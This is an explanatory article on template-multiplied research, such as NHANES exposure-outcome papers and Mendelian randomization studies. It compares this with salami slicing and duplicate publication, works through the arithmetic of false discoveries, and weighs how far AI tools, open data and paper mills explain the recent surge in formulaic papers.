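# Template-Multiplied Research and the Measurement of Novelty in AI-Assisted Science

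## What is template-multiplied research?

Template-multiplied research is work in which people or AI systems turn one study design into many papers by changing only a few of its parts. A well-documented case in public health involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. The survey recruits around 10,000 new participants in each two-year cycle. Its 2021–2023 edition has more than 700 variables, and anyone can download the data.

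The sentence "exposure X is associated with outcome Y" can serve as a template for many papers. A researcher can fill in vitamin D for X and depression for Y, run a standard regression that adjusts for age, sex and smoking, and write up the result as a paper. Replacing vitamin D with blood cadmium gives another paper. With 100 exposures and 50 outcomes there are 5,000 pairs, so this one design can yield 5,000 papers.

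Real lists can be longer. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, compiled 217 exposures and 162 outcomes for NHANES alone. That makes 35,154 pairs, though many would be medically pointless. Authors can get more analyses from the same design by restricting it to one sex, an age band or a run of survey years. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, point out that authors can also reverse the exposure and the outcome. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, suspects that some groups start without a hypothesis, "build a matrix of variables" and correlate them until something reaches statistical significance.

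### Templates, slots and ports

A template is a fixed research design with blanks, called slots. A slot can hold a dataset, a variable, a model or a field of study. In the NHANES papers, the exposure and the outcome are the slots, while the survey, the regression and the usual adjustments stay the same. When authors fill in one template many times and present each version as a separate contribution, the papers are template-multiplied output.

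"Porting" is a neutral term for applying an existing method or idea to a new field, dataset or problem. For example, a team might port the one-exposure, one-outcome design from NHANES to the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Some ports take an afternoon, but others take serious work because the method rests on assumptions that fail in the new setting.

Finance research can also be produced from templates. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, mined accounting data for more than 30,000 signals that might predict stock returns. They kept 95 that passed a strict set of tests, which according to Penn State included a comparison with 200 anomalies already in the finance literature. They then generated a standard report on each signal and used large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, to turn the reports into hundreds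 of complete papers. They did this openly, to demonstrate the process.

In machine learning, "template" is a term used in The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from the first idea to the finished manuscript. One version of the system starts from a template for a particular topic, such as language modelling. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), each run began with one or two seed ideas, such as changing the learning rate (how large a step a model takes at each training update). The system then had to come up with another 50. Each paper cost roughly $10–15 to produce.

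"Template-multiplied" describes how a body of work was produced. Researchers mostly use the terms "formulaic" and "redundant", which have different meanings. Suchak and colleagues call the NHANES papers formulaic because they share a design. Maupin and colleagues reserve "redundant" for papers that examine the same exposure and the same outcome in the same national population. By their rule, two studies of infertility and the same exposure are redundant even if one covers women aged 18 to 45 and the other women aged 20 to 45, but a paper on vitamin D and depression is not redundant with one on vitamin D and gum disease, however similar they read. The publisher Springer uses the word differently. Its *Duplicate submission / publication and redundant publication* gives "salami publishing" as another name for redundant publication. Anyone comparing figures on "redundancy" from two sources should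 check which definition each uses.

### Four practices that look alike

*Overlapping Publications*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), defines duplicate publication as publishing a paper that overlaps substantially with an earlier one without clearly referring to it. One harm is that a reader who pools the evidence may count the same patients twice. For example, a paediatrics journal withdrew a review of climate change and child health in 2025 after its editors learned that another journal had already published an article with the same title and essentially the same text. The *Retraction notice regarding "The impact of climate change on pediatric health"* (2025) gives duplication as the reason.

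Salami slicing means splitting one study's data or findings into more papers than the content calls for. The US Office of Research Integrity cites an example from Kassirer and Angell, two former editors of *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Researchers tested an intervention in a birthing centre, then sent the results for the mothers to one journal and the results for the infants to another, although the two belonged together. Splitting can be reasonable, as when a study follows people for decades, provided that researchers disclose in each paper how its data relate to the others. Elsherif explains in *Salami slicing* that without this disclosure, readers cannot tell that the findings come from one dataset.

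Template multiplication reuses a study design with different variables or databases. Suchak and colleagues describe a research group that submitted two NHANES analyses at the same time to different journals. One linked body shape index to calcium deposits in the abdominal aorta, the other linked it to cognitive impairment, and both were accepted. One could fairly call this salami slicing too, because a single group drew both papers from a single survey. But salami slicing is limited to the material in one study, while a template can be applied to more variables and then to other databases. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, expect authors to move on to other databases once they have exhausted NHANES.

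Fabrication is different from template-multiplied research. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Introduction to RCR* defines it as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Retraction Watch (2019), a news site that tracks problems in published research, reported the agency's finding that a former postdoctoral researcher at the US National Cancer Institute had invented data for 59 experiments that never took place. Of the data files, 54 came from one Excel template with a single creation date. A fabricator can therefore use a template, but these files were fraudulent because the experiments never happened, whereas template-multiplied papers that use NHANES data draw on blood measurements from real participants.

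Paper mills, organisations that produce manuscripts for sale, may both refill templates and invent data. Maupin and colleagues suspect that mills are behind much of the recent surge in repeated NHANES papers, but they concede that a manuscript alone does not show whether its authors bought it or were newcomers who used an AI tool to enter an unfamiliar field. Some researchers may repeat an analysis because they missed the earlier paper, and the first paper in any set of repeats is not itself a repeat.

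A templated paper can also be honest and correct. Suchak and colleagues collected 28 NHANES papers that each linked one variable to depression. Each paper had tested its own link without accounting for the other tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 5,000 tests of unrelated pairs would produce about 250 "significant" results by chance. Suchak and colleagues therefore corrected the 28 results jointly with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows. Thirteen of the 28 links stayed significant.

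Thirteen out of 28 is a poor score for a published literature but well above zero, and Byrne and Stender accept that some of these papers could have scientific value. The correction was arguably lenient, since nobody knows how many other pairs the teams tried and dropped. It also accounts only for chance, so a link can survive it and still reflect a third factor, such as poverty, that affects both the exposure and the outcome.

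### New compared with what?

The dispute over templated papers is largely about novelty. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) start from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of prior work. That body of work is the reference pool. A novelty measure is any procedure that scores how new a paper or idea is relative to a reference pool.

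Liu and Zhai write s(P, C) for the score that a measure gives to paper P against pool C. Add a copy of P to the pool, and a sensible measure must return a lower score:

s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C)

Replace the pool with papers from a distant field, and the score should rise. Not a word of P has changed in either case.

An author and a critic can disagree in good faith about whether an NHANES paper is new, because they may compare it with different pools of papers. Suppose it is the first to link blood cadmium with hearing loss. It is new compared with other papers about cadmium and hearing, but compared with other NHANES papers that use the same regression, only the two variable names are new. Neither pool is the correct one. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, observe that no knowledge base covers every discipline and period, so almost every measure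 captures novelty only within some local context. They also report an older division of scientific novelty into new hypotheses, new methods and new results. A templated paper nearly always has a new result and, almost by definition, no new method. Whether "cadmium might affect hearing" counts as a new hypothesis depends on whether anyone had a reason to propose it.

Novelty is also separate from correctness, usefulness and influence. A new claim can be false, while a correct and careful study may be useful even if it is the fifth trial of the same drug. New work can also go unnoticed, as Zhao and Zhang illustrate with Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which was not recognized until 34 years after publication. They distinguish novelty from originality, which adds the power to stimulate later research, and from breakthrough, which adds major impact.

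In practice, people find these qualities hard to separate. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, asked its reviewers in 2022 and 2023 to rate novelty separately. Among papers with extreme ratings on which the reviewers agreed, Liu and Zhai found that a high or low rating for technical novelty matched the decision to accept or reject in 93.5% of cases. Some match is natural because good papers tend to be more novel, but one this close suggests that reviewers were partly rating how much they liked the paper.

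### Embeddings, judges and automated researchers

Checking 5,000 papers for repetition by hand is impractical, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison. One common tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text. The model is designed to give similar lists to texts with similar content. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by treating each as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means that the arrows point in almost the same direction, so the model represents the two texts as similar.

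Another tool is the LLM judge, a large language model used here to score how new an idea or paper is, or to decide whether it is new. Some judges search earlier papers first, while others rely on what the model learned in training. Still others only rank a batch of ideas against one another, which makes the batch itself the reference pool. Many automated research systems use a judge to choose which ideas to pursue.

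Such systems now work on AI safety too. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and deals with failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. The term comes from *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Nine copies of Claude each had a workspace and access to a shared forum for exchanging findings and a server that scored their methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who describe the experiment in the technical report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents an open problem: how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

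Repetition can evidently arise without anyone choosing a template. These agents were not given one, but when the researchers ran the experiment without giving each copy a different starting point, all the copies quickly settled on similar ideas.

### Why the number of results matters

Readers outside a specialty often treat a point as settled because several papers agree on it. The vitamin D example shows how this can mislead them. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers reporting that vitamin D levels are associated with depression. Diaz-Amaya and colleagues analyzed the same survey more thoroughly and found that the association disappeared after they adjusted for diet quality and reliable access to food. The three simpler papers have 30 citations in total, compared with 2 for the more thorough one.

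Byrne and Stender urge funders and universities to stop rewarding publications more than knowledge, because a publish-or-perish system can reduce a public dataset to little more than a source of papers. These papers also burden reviewers, because a person must still read each manuscript, even if it took almost no effort to write.

AI makes the shortcut even less reliable. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an automated system that produced 166 complete papers on 67 topics, and cautions that a complete paper is not the same as strong research. Anthropic expects that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Evaluating them includes working out how many separate ideas there are. In a larger study Anthropic published in August 2026, automated researchers worked on ten alignment failures. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they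 proposed used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

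## What is known about salami slicing and the least publishable unit?

Scientists complained about inflated paper counts long before AI could write a paper. William Broad's *The publishing game* (*Science*, 1981) apparently introduced the term "least publishable unit", meaning the smallest amount of new material that a journal will accept as a paper. Broad recalled that James Watson became an associate professor at Harvard with 18 publications, including the famous paper on DNA. *Publish and perish*, a later article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, retells the story and adds that most candidates by then would need at least 50 papers, or even 100.

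In the 2024 blog post *Recent encounters with atom-thin salami slicing*, Reese Richardson traces the salami metaphor to a 1982 editorial in *Geoscience Canada*, published a year after Broad's article. The image comes from Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Stalinist leader, who used "salami tactics" to describe how he cut a rival party apart piece by piece.

*The New England Journal of Medicine* addressed the problem in two editorials. According to Roig's *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices*, Angell and Relman advised authors in the first, from 1989, not to divide a complex study if its results make most sense as a single whole. In the second, from 1995, Kassirer and Angell described the birthing-centre study and a manuscript about a molecular marker that might predict the course of a cancer. Another journal had received the results for a second marker,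 measured in the same specimens. A doctor would need to see both sets of results together to know which marker predicts better, or whether the pair predicts better than either one alone.

### Three ways to reuse data

The US Office of Research Integrity now distinguishes several ways authors get extra papers out of old data. In augmentation, they republish the old data with some new data added. A team that has reported on 200 patients might add 40 and report on 240. The averages and graphs change a little, so the second paper looks like a separate study. In disaggregation, authors drop some data points, perhaps by redefining who counts as an outlier, and publish the rest. The Office calls salami slicing "segmentation" and accepts that it is not always duplication, because two slices need not repeat any data.

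All three can lead readers to mistake one group of patients for two. The Office of Research Integrity recounts a 1989 case in which two journals published reports, five months apart, of a serious lung complication of a new heart drug. The author lists differed, but both teams worked at the same medical school and their patients appeared identical. Anyone who counted published complications would have overestimated how often the drug caused them.

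### How duplicates made a drug look better

Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured this kind of damage for ondansetron, a drug against nausea and vomiting after surgery. While reviewing the evidence, they noticed that one large trial had been published three times. They then searched for every full report of a randomised trial of the drug in surgical patients and found 84, covering 11,980 patients who had received ondansetron. Nine trials accounted for 23 of these reports. Removing the 14 duplicates left 70 trials and 8,645 patients, so counting every report as a separate trial overstated the number of patients given the drug by 39%.

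The duplicates were hard to spot. One preliminary report mentioned in a footnote that a full paper would follow, but no other report made the connection clear. Four pairs of reports described identical trials but had no authors in common. Investigators from one large trial published parts of it in four further papers. Three of those papers named a different anaesthetic from the main report, and one of the three also combined patients from an earlier paper with new ones. Tramèr and colleagues had to write to the authors for confirmation. The manufacturer gave them a list of trials, but the list did not separate originals from duplicates.

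A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials into one estimate. Tramèr and colleagues ran one on the comparison with the most duplicates, 4 mg of intravenous ondansetron against placebo. They expressed the benefit as a number needed to treat, the number of patients who must receive the drug to prevent vomiting in one who would have vomited on placebo. A lower number means the drug works better.

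| Reports in the pool | How many | Number needed to treat (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with no duplicates | 16 | 9.5 (6.9–15) |
| Original reports of trials with duplicates | 3 | 3.9 (3.3–4.8) |
| All original reports | 19 | 6.4 (5.3–7.9) |
| Duplicates of the three trials | 6 | 3.3 (2.8–3.8) |
| Originals and duplicates together | 25 | 4.9 (4.4–5.6) |

Including the duplicates lowered the number needed to treat from 6.4 to 4.9, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as a 23% overestimate of the drug's efficacy. The number needed to treat is one divided by the difference in vomiting rates, so ondansetron seemed to prevent vomiting in about 20 of every 100 patients, when the original reports supported about 16. This brought the drug just within the team's preset definition of a clinically relevant benefit.

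The confidence interval also narrowed, because the calculation counted repeated patients as new, independent ones. This would tend to happen whichever trials the investigators had republished. The estimate moved because they had republished the trials with the best results. Republishing trials at random would have made the estimate look more certain without shifting it in a predictable direction.

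The 23% comes from one drug, and from the comparison where duplication was worst, so it is not a typical figure for medicine. All 23 reports also seem to come from trials the manufacturer sponsored. Still, nobody had caught the duplication through ordinary use of the literature, and a widely cited review and a standard textbook had both used the duplicated data.

### How common is slicing?

Estimates of how common salami slicing is in medical disciplines range from 0.4% to 11.6%. The highest figure apparently comes from *Redundant surgical publications* (Schein and Paladugu, 2001), which examined 660 original articles that three leading surgical journals published in 1998. Schein and Paladugu searched PubMed for the names of each article's first, second and last authors together with a few words from its title, then read the full text of anything suspicious and compared it with the original.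 They classed 77 of the papers they found as salami slices, and 77 divided by 660 is a little under 11.7%. The share of articles with a slice may be lower, because one article can have several.

Hennessey, Williams and colleagues (2012), in *Duplicate publications*, used much the same search on 723 articles from the *Journal of Urology* and classed only seven, or 1%, as salami-sliced. Urologists may slice less than surgeons do, but the investigators in both studies had to judge which results belonged together, and differences in how strictly they judged could explain a good part of the gap.

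The true rates are probably higher than these searches suggest. A search by author name would have missed the four pairs of ondansetron reports with no shared authors. The searches also began from prominent journals and covered only papers in a medical database. Plagiarism software is little help, because two slices of a study often share no text. Šupak Smolčić (2013), in *Salami publication*, knew of no program that could detect such slices and thought that editors would rarely suspect slicing unless they saw both manuscripts. Jefferson (1998), in *Redundant publication in biomedical sciences*, cites much higher estimates, 10 to 25% of the literature, but these are for redundant publication as a whole.

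### What the rules forbid

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, defined salami publication in one case as papers that "cover the same population, methods, and question". Authors may write two papers to test completely separate hypotheses, but may not split a study by outcome. If two-thirds of the data overlap, COPE calls the result redundant publication instead.

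A second case involved two students who had tested samples from the same patients for two pathogens. Each wrote a thesis, and separate papers then went to two journals. Members of COPE's council replied that two students each needing a publication was not a strong reason for two papers. They gave two grounds for calling multiple papers from one group of patients unethical: the questions are so closely related that the authors could easily have combined the papers, and the authors did not tell the journal about the related paper.

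COPE's *Redundant (duplicate) publication in a submitted manuscript* (2015), a flowchart for editors, recommends asking authors to add a missing reference or remove repeated material when the overlap is minor. It recommends treating the overlap as major if they have tried to hide it, for example by changing the title or the order of authors. If they have no satisfactory explanation, it recommends rejecting the manuscript and possibly reporting the author to their superior.

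The ICMJE has a separate rule for manuscripts based on the same dataset, including data from public databases. Editors should consider each manuscript independently, but the papers "should add substantially to each other" and cite earlier papers from the same data. The committee does not define "substantially." Its January 2026 revision added a section on AI in publishing, but ICMJE (2026) does not list the rules on overlapping papers among the changes.

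Many journals have no policy of their own on salami slicing. *Duplicate and salami publication* (Ding, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) examined the policies of 209 journals in public health and general medicine. Only 13% had policies on both duplicate and salami publication. Another 36% covered duplicates alone, 33% only pointed to a general guideline or checklist, and 18% had nothing. Journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, did no better. The existing policies on slicing were inconsistent and did not define which ways of dividing a study were improper.

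### The case for small papers

Some writers defend the least publishable unit, including Whitney Owen in an essay titled "In Defense of the Least Publishable Unit". *In praise of publons* (2012), a post on the blog Condensed Concepts, advises researchers to start preparing a paper as soon as they have one publishable result, such as a new equation or measurement. This makes large projects manageable and keeps perfectionists from always waiting for one more result. *Least publishable unit*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that a short paper is easy to digest and may contain all that a reader needs, although several short papers take up more pages than one combined article and make readers follow cross-references.

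Some studies are big enough to justify many papers. Šupak Smolčić's examples are the Framingham study of heart disease, which began in 1948 with 5,209 people, and the Nurses' Health Study, which began in 1976 with 122,000 nurses. Šupak Smolčić also gives a smaller example, in which two groups worked with the same acute pancreatitis patients. One group studied whether a protein in the blood predicted complications, and the other studied whether feeding patients through the gut helped them. The groups can publish separate papers as long as each paper cites the other and makes clear that it reports only part of a larger trial.

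Slicing is not always the authors' idea. In the case that led to COPE's definition, the authors said a journal had asked them to divide their outcomes. Their papers cited one another, but a referee could not work out how many participants appeared in more than one.

The case for small papers reasonably addresses the complaint that they waste reviewers' time and scatter results, but not the complaint about double counting, which depends on whether readers can tell which participants the papers share.

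### Why a refilled template passes the test

Together, the rules test whether the papers share a population, a method and a question, and whether the authors disclosed the connection. This test works well on one of the cases Richardson collected, in which six papers appeared in the same journal within four months, with the same ethics approval number and mostly the same authors. Each paper took different measurements of the lower jaw from dental X-rays and related them to the patient's sex. COPE's rule against splitting a study by outcome closely fits these papers.

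It would also catch a far larger case. Richardson found 39 papers on water-repellent surfaces and dust on solar panels that had a common co-author and repeatedly shared images. In an overlapping set, at least 25 papers used the same X-ray diffraction pattern to identify the minerals in dust samples. The only changes to its labels were spelling corrections, such as "Quarz" to "Quartz". The Royal Society of Chemistry has since retracted several of the group's papers.

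Another of Richardson's cases passes checks for salami slicing. Eight papers each took a narrow medical topic, such as Tourette syndrome or Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome (a heart rhythm disorder), counted how many first authors were men and how many were women, and forecast the trend, sometimes from only four data points. Seven of the eight acknowledged help from the same company, which sells research mentoring and article writing. But the papers had different authors, and each topic had its own set of articles to count. The method was the same every time, but the data and the literal question were new, so there were no shared participants to disclose.

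COPE once advised on papers from three groups of hospitals, which compared procedure A with B, A with C, and B with C. One hospital's patients were likely to appear in all three papers. COPE's advisers called this an apparent example of salami slicing and said the hospitals should have submitted a single manuscript. If each group had treated different patients, the three comparisons could have been legitimate separate studies. The objection rests largely on the shared patients, and papers that apply a template to new data don't share any.

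Papers that reuse NHANES survey data fall somewhere in between. They share a population and a method, but each asks a different question by changing the exposure or outcome, and naming the survey discloses the data source. The ICMJE's requirement that papers add substantially to each other might stop some of them, but it applies only to manuscripts based on the same dataset, so an author can avoid it by repeating the design with UK Biobank data.

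It is not clear that such papers should be caught by the rules, which exist mainly to stop readers from counting the same evidence twice. A paper about Tourette syndrome duplicates no data from one about heart rhythm. The eight authorship papers repeat a design, including its weakness of forecasting from a handful of points. An editor who checks two manuscripts for shared patients will miss this repetition, which shows up only when someone compares the designs of many papers, often by different authors and in different journals.

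## What happened when AI made filling a template cheap?

Suchak and colleagues compared the designs of many NHANES papers. They searched paper titles in the PubMed and Scopus databases for "NHANES" together with "association" or "correlation" and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and kept the papers that linked a single predictor to a health condition. The search covered January 2014 to 9 October 2024 and found 341 papers in 147 journals.

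The count rose from 33 papers in 2022 to 82 in 2023, then to 190 in 2024 by 9 October. Times Higher Education's *Flood of AI-assisted research ‘weakening quality of science’* reports just four such papers between 2014 and 2021, but Suchak and colleagues give an average of four per year. Their totals confirm the average, since subtracting the 2022–2024 papers from the total of 341 leaves 36 for the eight years from 2014 to 2021. Of these, 25 appeared before 2021 and 11 in 2021.

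Many authors used only part of the available data. Suchak and colleagues looked closely at 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score calculated from blood cell counts. Ten left out years for which the survey had the necessary data. Of two papers on diabetes, one used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. Other authors in the wider collection restricted their analysis to one sex or an age range.

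An author may have a good reason for such a choice, but each choice also adds a chance of a significant result. The ten two-year surveys from 1999 to 2018 contain 55 different runs of consecutive surveys. A reader who sees one run in a paper cannot tell whether the authors tried others. Uncorrected tests also accumulate across papers, such as the 28 on depression, 24 of which came out in 2023 or 2024.

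### Repeats of the same question

Maupin and colleagues counted papers that studied the same exposure, outcome and population as another paper. They began with 15,597 papers from January 2021 to July 2025 and removed those on a separate Korean survey. Matching titles against their lists of exposures and outcomes left 3,465 papers. After checking titles and abstracts by hand, they classed 411 as redundant, covering 156 exposure–outcome pairs.

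Most of these pairs had two or three papers, but three pairs had six each. One of those three pairs was chronic kidney disease and the oxidative balance score, which combines diet and lifestyle factors thought to affect oxidative damage. All six papers on it appeared within a year. The number of redundant papers rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182.

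The 411 papers are 12% of the 3,465, but this percentage does not apply to NHANES research in general, because Maupin and colleagues built their lists partly from variables they associated with paper mills. They also left out studies of special groups, such as cancer survivors, and may have missed repeats with less obvious titles.

Some repeats would happen by accident, because the more papers authors write from one list of variables, the more often two teams will pick the same pair. For the three heavily repeated pairs that Maupin and colleagues traced, authors often submitted at nearly the same time, before they could have read each other's papers. A paper mill selling one analysis to several customers would produce this pattern, but so would separate teams using the same template. The journals have a weaker excuse, because in 67 cases the repeats appeared in the same journal, including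 29 in *Frontiers in Nutrition*.

Maupin and colleagues also used LLMs to rewrite three published papers, spending about two hours on each, and ran the results through iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that compares wording. The overall similarity scores were 26%, 19% and 14%. No single source contributed more than 5%, the level above which the team expected an editor would look more closely. The test was small, and no editor or reviewer saw the manuscripts. It shows that AI can produce such copies with little work, but not how many of the 411 papers were produced that way.

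### Nine datasets above the forecast

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, extended the search to 36 health and biomedical datasets. They counted the papers from 2014 to 2025 that mentioned each dataset in the title or abstract. They then fitted a standard forecasting model, ARIMA, to the counts up to 2022 and projected the trend forward. They flagged nine datasets whose 2025 counts were above the forecast's 95% interval.

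| Dataset | Contents | Papers in 2025 relative to 2022 | Country with the largest growth (papers, 2022 to 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US death and disease statistics | 17.4× | Pakistan (1 to 553) |
| TriNetX | Hospital records, under licence | 8.0× | United States (205 to 1,309) |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects in the US | 5.6× | China (102 to 843) |
| FinnGen | Finnish genetic and health data | 5.5× | China (76 to 569) |
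| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | 3.2× | China (427 to 2,389) |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9× | China (442 to 1,208) |
| NHANES | US health and nutrition survey | 2.4× | China (856 to 4,043) |
| UK Biobank | British health and genetic data | 2.3× | China (463 to 1,596) |
| MIMIC-III and IV | Intensive-care records | 2.3× | China (381 to 1,017) |

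Together the nine had 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025. The 2025 total exceeded the forecast from the earlier trend by 11,577, about half of that year's papers. By comparison, the number of papers that mentioned "genomics" grew 1.4-fold, and the number for the median dataset grew 1.2-fold.

The excess is a rough figure because each forecast is based on only nine annual counts. It also includes good papers, and UK Biobank released new data during the period, which would have attracted more research anyway.

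Titles give some independent evidence of templates. The word "trends" appeared in 20% of titles of CDC WONDER papers in 2022 and 69% in 2025, and most of those studies used the same software and workflow. In the genomics comparison, no word's share changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. The largest shift for UK Biobank was 4 points, so the evidence for a surge in templated papers is much weaker there.

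Some of the rise in the earlier NHANES count may come from authors giving their papers more uniform titles, although that could hardly account for all of it. Suchak and colleagues searched titles for "NHANES", "association" and "cross-sectional". Between 2022 and 2025, the share of NHANES papers with the survey's acronym in the title rose from about 22% to 43%, and the other two terms also became more common.

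Some templates need almost no analysis. The Global Burden of Disease study publishes large tables of estimates. Authors can extract the estimates for one disease or country and present them as a paper. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* asks how original such extracts are, given that the figures are already published.

### Mendelian randomization

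A similar surge took place in Mendelian randomization, a method that uses genetic variants to test whether an exposure causes a disease. People inherit variants more or less at random, so if those with variants that raise cholesterol have more heart disease, this suggests that cholesterol contributes to the disease. In the two-sample version, researchers take the link between the variants and the exposure from one genetic study and the link between the variants and the disease from another. Both sets of results are often free online, so researchers can reuse the same template with a different exposure or disease.

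Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden (2025), in *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*, report that the number of publications using Mendelian randomization has almost doubled each year since 2022, reaching just over 6,500 in 2024. *PLOS One* alone received nearly 1,800 such manuscripts that year. Many asked questions that earlier papers had already addressed, such as whether smoking affects cancer of the larynx, and some used identical methods.

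Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025), in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, inspected about a hundred of the most recent papers using the method and found signs of low quality in a large majority, including pairs of variables that there was little reason to study. At the *European Journal of Epidemiology*, which published their analysis, the method's share of submissions rose from 3.1% in 2020 to 13.0% in 2024.

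Hemani and colleagues still consider the method valuable when researchers use it carefully. They compare the surge to an earlier wave of poor meta-analyses, which did not stop good meta-analyses from being useful.

### How many of the findings are false?

Suppose authors test all 5,000 exposure–outcome pairs in the grid from the first section and publish every significant result. Suppose also that 5% of the pairs, or 250, have a real association, that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real association (its power), and that the significance threshold is the usual 0.05.

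The tests detect 80% of the 250 real associations, which gives 200 true positives. The other 4,750 pairs have no association, but 5% of them pass the threshold by chance, which gives about 238 false positives. The authors can now write about 438 papers, each with a significant result, and 54% of those results are false.

In general, if π is the share of tested pairs with a real association, α the threshold and 1 − β the power, the expected share of significant results that are false is:

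α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + (1 − β)π]

The answer depends heavily on π:

| Pairs with a real association | True positives | False positives | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (50) | 40 | 248 | 86% |
| 5% (250) | 200 | 238 | 54% |
| 20% (1,000) | 800 | 200 | 20% |

The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so a team that tests 50 pairs should expect the same percentage of false results as a team that tests 5,000. Making tests easier to run therefore does not by itself make each paper less reliable, but it does increase the number of false findings in print. It may also lower π, because authors who can test a pair with very little effort have less reason to stick to plausible ones.

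The calculation assumes one test per pair. An author who makes five independent attempts at an unrelated pair has a 23% chance of at least one significant result. Attempts that use overlapping NHANES years are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

In *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk*, Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai (2026) tested, in a single study, a real grid of 619 exposures and 305 measured traits, such as body mass index and blood sugar. NHANES had enough data to test 123,774 of the pairs. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests and here gives about 0.0000004. At that threshold, 5,674 pairs (5%) passed. Under a less strict correction, which aims to keep false results to 5% of those that pass, 15,386 pairs (12%) passed.

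Of the pairs that passed Bonferroni, 41% reached the ordinary 0.05 threshold in more than one of the separate surveys, compared with 0.8% of those that failed both corrections. A real but small association can easily miss the threshold in a single survey, so the other 59% were not necessarily false.

Even a real association may matter little. A single exposure typically accounted for 0.14% of the variation in a trait, beyond what age, sex, income and other demographic factors explained. The apparent direction of an association may also be wrong. People with more cadmium in their blood tended to have a higher body mass index, but the association reversed when Patel and colleagues adjusted for demographic factors.

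### How much of the surge did AI cause?

Most of the growth came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as Maupin and colleagues note. The timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused the growth, because other things changed in the same years. Spick and colleagues trained their forecast on data up to 2022 because they expected AI to have an effect from 2023. Their method therefore can't separate the effect of AI from that of any other change after 2022.

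Some of the growth started too early for ChatGPT to explain it. The papers that Suchak and colleagues counted tripled from 11 in 2021 to 33 in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. These are small numbers, but research using Mendelian randomization also grew early. Hemani and colleagues estimate that submissions to their journal from China that used this method doubled every 1.2 years from 2015, compared with every 2.7 years for other submissions from China.

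Easier access to data and software is a good explanation for this early growth. Packages for downloading and analyzing NHANES data existed well before ChatGPT, and one of them, RNHANES, had its latest release in 2019. For Mendelian randomization, the free platform OpenGWAS/MR-Base automates much of the analysis. It grew from about 20,000 users in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025, with roughly 90% of the increase in China. *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* likewise attributes the explosion of poor papers to public data that anyone with internet access can analyze.

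Paper mills were also growing. Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, reports that the number of suspected mill papers published each year has doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for scientific papers overall. The suspected papers come disproportionately from fields that investigators have searched. Richardson suspects that mills prefer fields where they can put new elements into a template. That preference would draw them to public health datasets with or without AI.

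Paper mills also need a way into journals. In *Scale and Resilience in Organizations Enabling Systematic Scientific Fraud*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues identified 45 editors at *PLOS One* who had handled problematic papers far more often than chance would predict. They also traced one broker's changing list of 188 journals over seven years. A business with reliable access to journals can sell more papers even if its writing tools stay the same.

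The differences between datasets are more informative than the overall timing. Chatbots became available to users of every dataset at about the same time, yet NHANES, FinnGen and Global Burden of Disease papers rose above their earlier trends in 2023, FAERS papers in 2024, and CDC WONDER and TriNetX papers mostly in 2025. The number of papers using The Cancer Genome Atlas, which researchers can also download automatically, fell by about a fifth between 2022 and 2025, so open data and AI were evidently not enough to cause a surge there. The pattern fits a template that spreads from one dataset to another as authors or paper mills discover each dataset. AI could still have helped the template spread, especially as the models improved.

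Across the nine datasets, the number of papers from China grew 4.2-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for the rest of the world. The growth in TriNetX papers, however, came mainly from the United States. Hemani and colleagues describe strong pressure on Chinese academics and hospital doctors to publish in international journals, but they also warn against dismissing good Chinese research because of paper mills. Pressure to publish is much older than the surge, so it cannot easily explain a sudden rise by itself, though it can explain who takes advantage when papers become easier to produce.

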